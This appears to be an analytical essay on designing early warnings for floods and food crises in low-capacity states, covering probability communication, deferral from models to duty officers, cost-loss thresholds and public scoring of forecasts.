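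People who understand a probability can still be put off by a forecast that doesn't come true. Surendra and colleagues also sent rain forecasts by voice call to about 27,000 farmers. After a forecast of rain that didn't come, farmers were 4.5 to 9 percentage points less likely to answer the next call, depending on the statistical method, from a base of about 61%. The drop appeared whether or not the message included a probability. The researchers counted any forecast of 50% or more as wrong if no rain fell, but a 60% forecast should fail four times in ten, so farmers were partly reacting to forecasts that were sound.

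Extra calls explaining that "80%" means eight times in ten reduced this effect, but the overall share of calls that farmers answered then fell by about three percentage points, probably because they were tired of them. Correct early forecasts helped more. When the first five were correct, a later false alarm did 36% less damage. Workshops may explain probabilities better than phone calls. Raloff reports in *Science News* that randomly chosen subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe were far more likely to turn rain forecasts into better harvests after attending workshops.

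### Marking forecasts that nobody has checked

A 30% flood forecast looks the same on a phone whether the river is well measured or not measured at all. The warning could show the difference, for example with a grey label reading "nobody has checked this forecast against floods here".

CERES, an automated system that forecasts food crises in 43 countries, uses six kinds of data, including rainfall, conflict and food prices (Pedersen 2026, *CERES*). If fewer than three are available for a country, the system still publishes a forecast, but it labels the country low-coverage and widens the range around the probability.

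That label depends on which data go into the model, not on whether its past forecasts came true. A country with all six data sources and no record of past forecasts gets no label, although its probabilities are just as untested. A flood system should report how often floods followed its past alerts, for example "12 past alerts here, 5 followed by floods". A simple checked-or-unchecked label would also be useless in a country where every river is unchecked, because every message would have the same label.

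The main risk of labelling a warning as uncertain is that people will discount a true one. Budimir and colleagues cite surveys in which openness about uncertainty reassured users, but most such research took place in richer countries. A label probably helps more on a duty officer's screen, where it can change what the officer does, than on a villager's phone.

### Damage instead of water levels

In 2013, forecasters accurately predicted Typhoon Haiyan's landfall in the Philippines two days ahead, but more than 7,000 people died. Tran and colleagues note that many residents didn't understand the term "storm surge". An impact-based warning describes the consequences instead, such as "the sea will come in higher than your roof".

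*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) gives weak support for making warnings specific. In a simulation with the message "Flood risk in your area", only 42% of participants took the recommended action within 20 minutes. In a separate study of 52 people, those who received tailored advice reported less mental effort than those who received general alerts. Neither study involved a real flood, and the tailored advice came from Lim's own system. Tran and colleagues also argue for impact-based warnings but do not test them.

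Describing damage requires knowing which houses flood at which water level, and low-capacity states often lack that information. Residents can supply some of it by pointing out how far past floods reached. Specific statements can also make a correct flood forecast look like a false alarm, as may happen if the message says water will reach the school and it stops at the playground. Giving a range, such as "between the playground and the school", reduces this problem.

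### When software refers a decision to a person

One machine-learning method for combining a model with an expert is selective prediction, in which the software gives no answer when it is unsure. The developer sets a penalty for referring a case to a person, and the software answers only when its expected penalty for error is lower.

Learning to defer also takes the expert's abilities into account. Developers train the software on past cases that record both the model's prediction and the expert's decision. It learns where the expert tends to be right and the model wrong, and refers those cases to the expert. It might send a forecaster every alert from below a dam, even when the model's confidence is high, because the forecaster usually knows when the gates will open.

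Both methods assume that somebody handles the cases the model refers. Suppose a river floods 20 times. The model gives a firm answer before eight of them, gets seven right, and refers the other 12 floods to a person. Its recall on the cases it answered is 88%. If nobody picks up the 12 referrals, the town gets warnings for only seven of the 20 floods, or 35%.

They also assume that the person knows something the model doesn't. An officer who sees only the model's output has nothing to add and will probably follow it. Learning to defer needs a long record of the expert's decisions. A town with four alerts a year would take decades to build one, and its staff will have changed by then. A record of daytime decisions is also weak evidence of how well the same person judges at three in the morning.

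A model's stated uncertainty is unreliable on rivers unlike those it was trained on. A network trained mostly on rivers without dams can give a 2% chance of flooding the day before a dam release causes a flood. Designers should therefore have the system refer a forecast for local judgement when nobody has checked its forecasts for that river, as well as when the probability is intermediate.

Lim's system comes closest to putting referral into practice for disaster warnings. When its confidence falls below a set level, it sends the case to a municipal operator with the data sources, the model version and an estimate of the uncertainty. It logs each recommendation, and staff in a municipal pilot rated their trust in it at 4.4 out of 5. A municipality that can run such a pilot probably has an operator available to review these cases. In Nepal, the national flood forecasting team had about four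 people in 2017. Its free helpline rang on two mobile phones, and the service didn't advertise the number widely because it couldn't handle many calls.

### One river and a part-time duty officer

In an example with invented figures, a model forecasts the chance of a flood three days ahead for a town on an ungauged river. Under a precautionary notice, 2,000 households would move animals, grain and documents uphill. This would cost each household about $10 in lost work, or $20,000 in total, and avoid $400,000 of damage if the flood comes. By the cost-loss rule, the notice is worthwhile when a flood is more than 5% likely.

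The duty officer's only other source of evidence is a boatman upstream who can see the river. He reports high water before nine in ten floods, and on two in ten occasions when no flood follows. If the model's forecast is 30%, a report of low water reduces it to about 5%, the threshold for acting. If the forecast is 1.2%, a report of high water raises it to the same threshold. Outside the range from 1.2% to 30%, his answer can't change the decision, so there is no point in asking the officer to call him.

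| Chance of a flood | What happens | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Nothing goes out | |
| 1% to 5% | The officer decides | Nothing goes out |
| 5% to 30% | The officer decides | The notice goes out |
| Above 30% | The notice goes out after an hour unless the officer vetoes it | The notice goes out |

When the forecast is above 30%, the officer needs more than one report to justify a veto. Two boatmen who independently report low water would justify a veto for forecasts of up to about 77%.

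The default matters because the officer will often be off duty for the whole time limit. The officer works from eight to four on weekdays, 40 of the week's 168 hours. If forecasts are equally likely to arrive at any hour, a 24-hour limit includes some office hours 76% of the time, and a six-hour limit 42% of the time. The table gives the average cost of each arrangement when the forecast is 10%, assuming that the officer always responds during office hours and that waiting does no harm.

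| | 24-hour limit | Six-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice goes out if nobody answers | $11,900 | $15,600 |
| Silence if nobody answers | $16,700 | $27,300 |
| Notice goes out at once, without an officer | $20,000 | $20,000 |

With a six-hour limit, the town would be better off without the officer if no notice goes out when nobody answers. If the notice goes out by default, the officer improves on an automatic notice under either limit. Issuing the forecast at nine every morning would also help, because the officer would then see five out of seven forecasts immediately.

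The rule changes on a steep stream that gives only six hours' warning. Suppose the system waits up to two hours for the local officer, who can be reached for only 30% of forecasts. Each two-hour wait loses a fifth of the warning's benefit because families have less time to move their belongings. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the forecast probability of a flood is between about 1.5% and 6%. Above 6%, the notice should go out at once. On such a stream, the officer's judgement is more useful beforehand, in setting these probability levels.

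Higher costs have the opposite effect. The table applies the same boatman's evidence to the earlier examples of evacuation and early harvest, assuming no cost of waiting.

| Action | Cost-loss ratio | Officer decides between |
|---|---|---|
| Moving animals and grain | 5% | 1% and 30% |
| Evacuation, counting lives | 10% | 2% and 47% |
| Harvesting rice early | 25% | 7% and 73% |

Few governments would let software order an evacuation on a 47% chance of disaster. A sensible compromise is to send notices that cause little disruption automatically and leave evacuation orders to an official. If the duty officer doesn't answer, the request should go to a deputy and then to the national centre. If each of the three answers half the time, independently of the others, one request in eight would go unanswered. The share would be higher at night, when all three may be asleep.

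All of these levels assume that a forecast of 10% means a 10% chance, which nobody can know on an unchecked river. If the true chance could be anywhere from half to twice the stated figure, the officer's range should widen to between 0.6% and 60%. This gives the "unchecked" label a practical effect, but it also means more calls for a part-time officer. The town can narrow the range again as it records outcomes.

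### Who sets the levels, and who else can raise the alarm

The town or district should control the danger level and the probabilities because it bears the consequences. A local committee would agree them, the national service would store them with a date, and the supplier could not change them without consent. In 2017 Nepal tried out standard procedures linking forecasts to actions, and one district respondent then suggested changing the thresholds based on that year's experience. District respondents also said that local actors lacked the resources to use the procedures well, so control over a threshold may be of little use without money to act on it.

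Trigger levels are harder to coordinate when they are chosen locally. *Anticipatory action in the 2025 Pakistan floods* reports difficulty in harmonising triggers, even though the schemes helped more than 26,000 people to evacuate. Two districts on opposite banks of a river could respond differently to the same forecast, for good reasons that residents won't know. Using the same messages in every district, even with different trigger levels, would at least prevent confusion over the wording.

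People on the river can provide a second trigger for warnings. In Nepal, volunteer gauge readers telephone communities downstream, which gives one to six hours' warning even when the national system misses the flood. This matters most for floods that the model doesn't forecast, since a veto can only stop an existing warning. A local trigger should therefore be able to start a precautionary notice by itself.

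Elders' knowledge needs the same test as the boatman's reports. Grey (2019) surveyed 217 households in Zimbabwe for *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households*. Some households found official forecasts unreliable or hard to understand and used indigenous knowledge instead. The survey is evidence that people use this knowledge, but it doesn't establish how accurate the knowledge is.

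Suppose an elder reads a sign, such as the colour of the water, that appears before six in ten floods and on three in ten other occasions. The elder's reading could change the decision on the town's notice only when the forecast chance of a flood is between about 3% and 8%, a much narrower range than the boatman's. It might still be worth using, because it costs nothing and people who trust the elder may be more willing to act. Recording every reading, including those not followed by a flood, would show within some years whether the elder's reading deserves more weight.

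### Scoring every forecast in public

Estimating these probabilities requires a log of every forecast, including those that led to no alert. CERES keeps such a log for food crises. Each week it estimates the chance that a country will reach each of the three worst levels of an international hunger scale, from crisis to famine, within 90 days. It stores every estimate with a date and a unique code in a public file. The operator has committed never to edit this file, and any edits would show in its change history.

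After 90 days, software compares the forecast with the official classification and calculates a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the crisis came, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the crisis comes and 0.49 if it doesn't. Pedersen announced the measures and minimum sample sizes in advance, so he can't later pick the ones that make the forecasts look best.

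The model behind this record is unproven. Pedersen set its coefficients himself, and his company sells subscriptions to the system. The model correctly flagged four severe past crises, but he already knew about those crises when he chose the coefficients, and he calls the result only a sanity check. The first outcomes were due in May 2026 and the first scores in June, but the company does not appear to have published an analysis of them.

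The scoring plan also has weaknesses that a flood service should avoid.

- The main comparison will be with the historical frequency of crises. Countries in crisis usually stay there for months, so a model that repeated the current classification would look skilful. By the standard that Aitken and colleagues propose, the fair comparison is with the current classification, which users already know.
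- The first score requires 100 forecasts, which 43 countries produce in three weeks. Three weekly forecasts for one country are almost the same forecast, so the real sample is closer to 43.
- As Pedersen writes the formula, an outcome counts as a crisis only if an official report says so within 30 days of the end of the 90-day forecast period. A country too disrupted to publish a report would count as having no crisis, and a correct forecast would look like a false alarm.

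The plan is also inconsistent about when to issue its top alert. Pedersen argues that a missed warning is worse than a false one, yet one of the two conditions for that alert is a 50% chance of an emergency. If misses are worse, the cost-loss rule puts the threshold below 50%.

A flood service could cheaply keep a similar archive. For each river and day, it would store the probability, the model version, the threshold, whether a notice went out, what the officer decided and how long the reply took. People outside the warning service, such as clinic staff or a road crew, would report floods. Publishing the log may make officers more cautious, because each veto becomes visible. Recording the officer's post and reason, but not their name, would reduce that pressure.

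### Suspending a feed

A national service also needs the power to stop a supplier's alerts for a river without the supplier's agreement. Stopping them is easy to justify when the data feed has frozen, but harder after a run of false alarms. If the supplier said that half its alerts would be correct, five false alarms in a row would occur by chance only 3% of the time, so something is probably wrong. If it said one in five would be correct, the same run would occur by chance 33% of the time.

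Alerts that are right one time in five still justify the town's precautionary notice, which is worthwhile at a 5% chance. An official annoyed by the false alarms might suspend a feed that is working properly. A better first step is to keep sending alerts but include only advice that is easy to follow. A suspension should expire after a few weeks unless somebody renews it, and the service should announce it on the radio, because people who rely on the alerts will otherwise take silence to mean safety.

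### Officials who bury a true warning

Critics can object that every official with a veto is another person who can stop a true warning. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of six of the century's deadliest and costliest weather disasters. In all six, forecasts were adequate, and the failures were in getting warnings out and responding to them. This supports the worry that warnings fail after the forecast, but it is weaker evidence against vetoes. The problems Tran and colleagues describe include unclear language and gaps in governance, which an automatic alert would not fix. The reluctance of Nepal's forecasters to share uncertainty is closer to the problem the critics describe.

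In the town example, even a careful officer will withhold some true warnings, because the river upstream is still low before one flood in ten. The benefit of fewer false alarms outweighs that loss across the officer's range. An officer might also sometimes withhold a notice without checking the river, perhaps from fear of being blamed for a false alarm.

| Model's forecast | Share of notices the officer can block without checking before the town would do better with automatic notices |
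|---|---|
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 25% | 3% |

The objection is therefore weak for doubtful forecasts and strong for fairly confident ones. If officers block one notice in ten without checking, the forecast probability at which notices should go out automatically falls from 30% to about 19%. In the earlier evacuation example, measured in lives, the limit at a 20% forecast is about 31% instead of 8%, because the loss from an unnecessary evacuation is larger relative to what a necessary one saves.

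Some safeguards need few resources. The rules could require the officer to give a reason and cite evidence for each veto, and to reconsider a blocked notice if the next forecast gives a higher probability. Village leaders could see the forecast at the same time as the officer, so that they can ask why no notice came. The log would also record how often a flood followed a blocked notice, and the town could lower the automatic level each time this happened.
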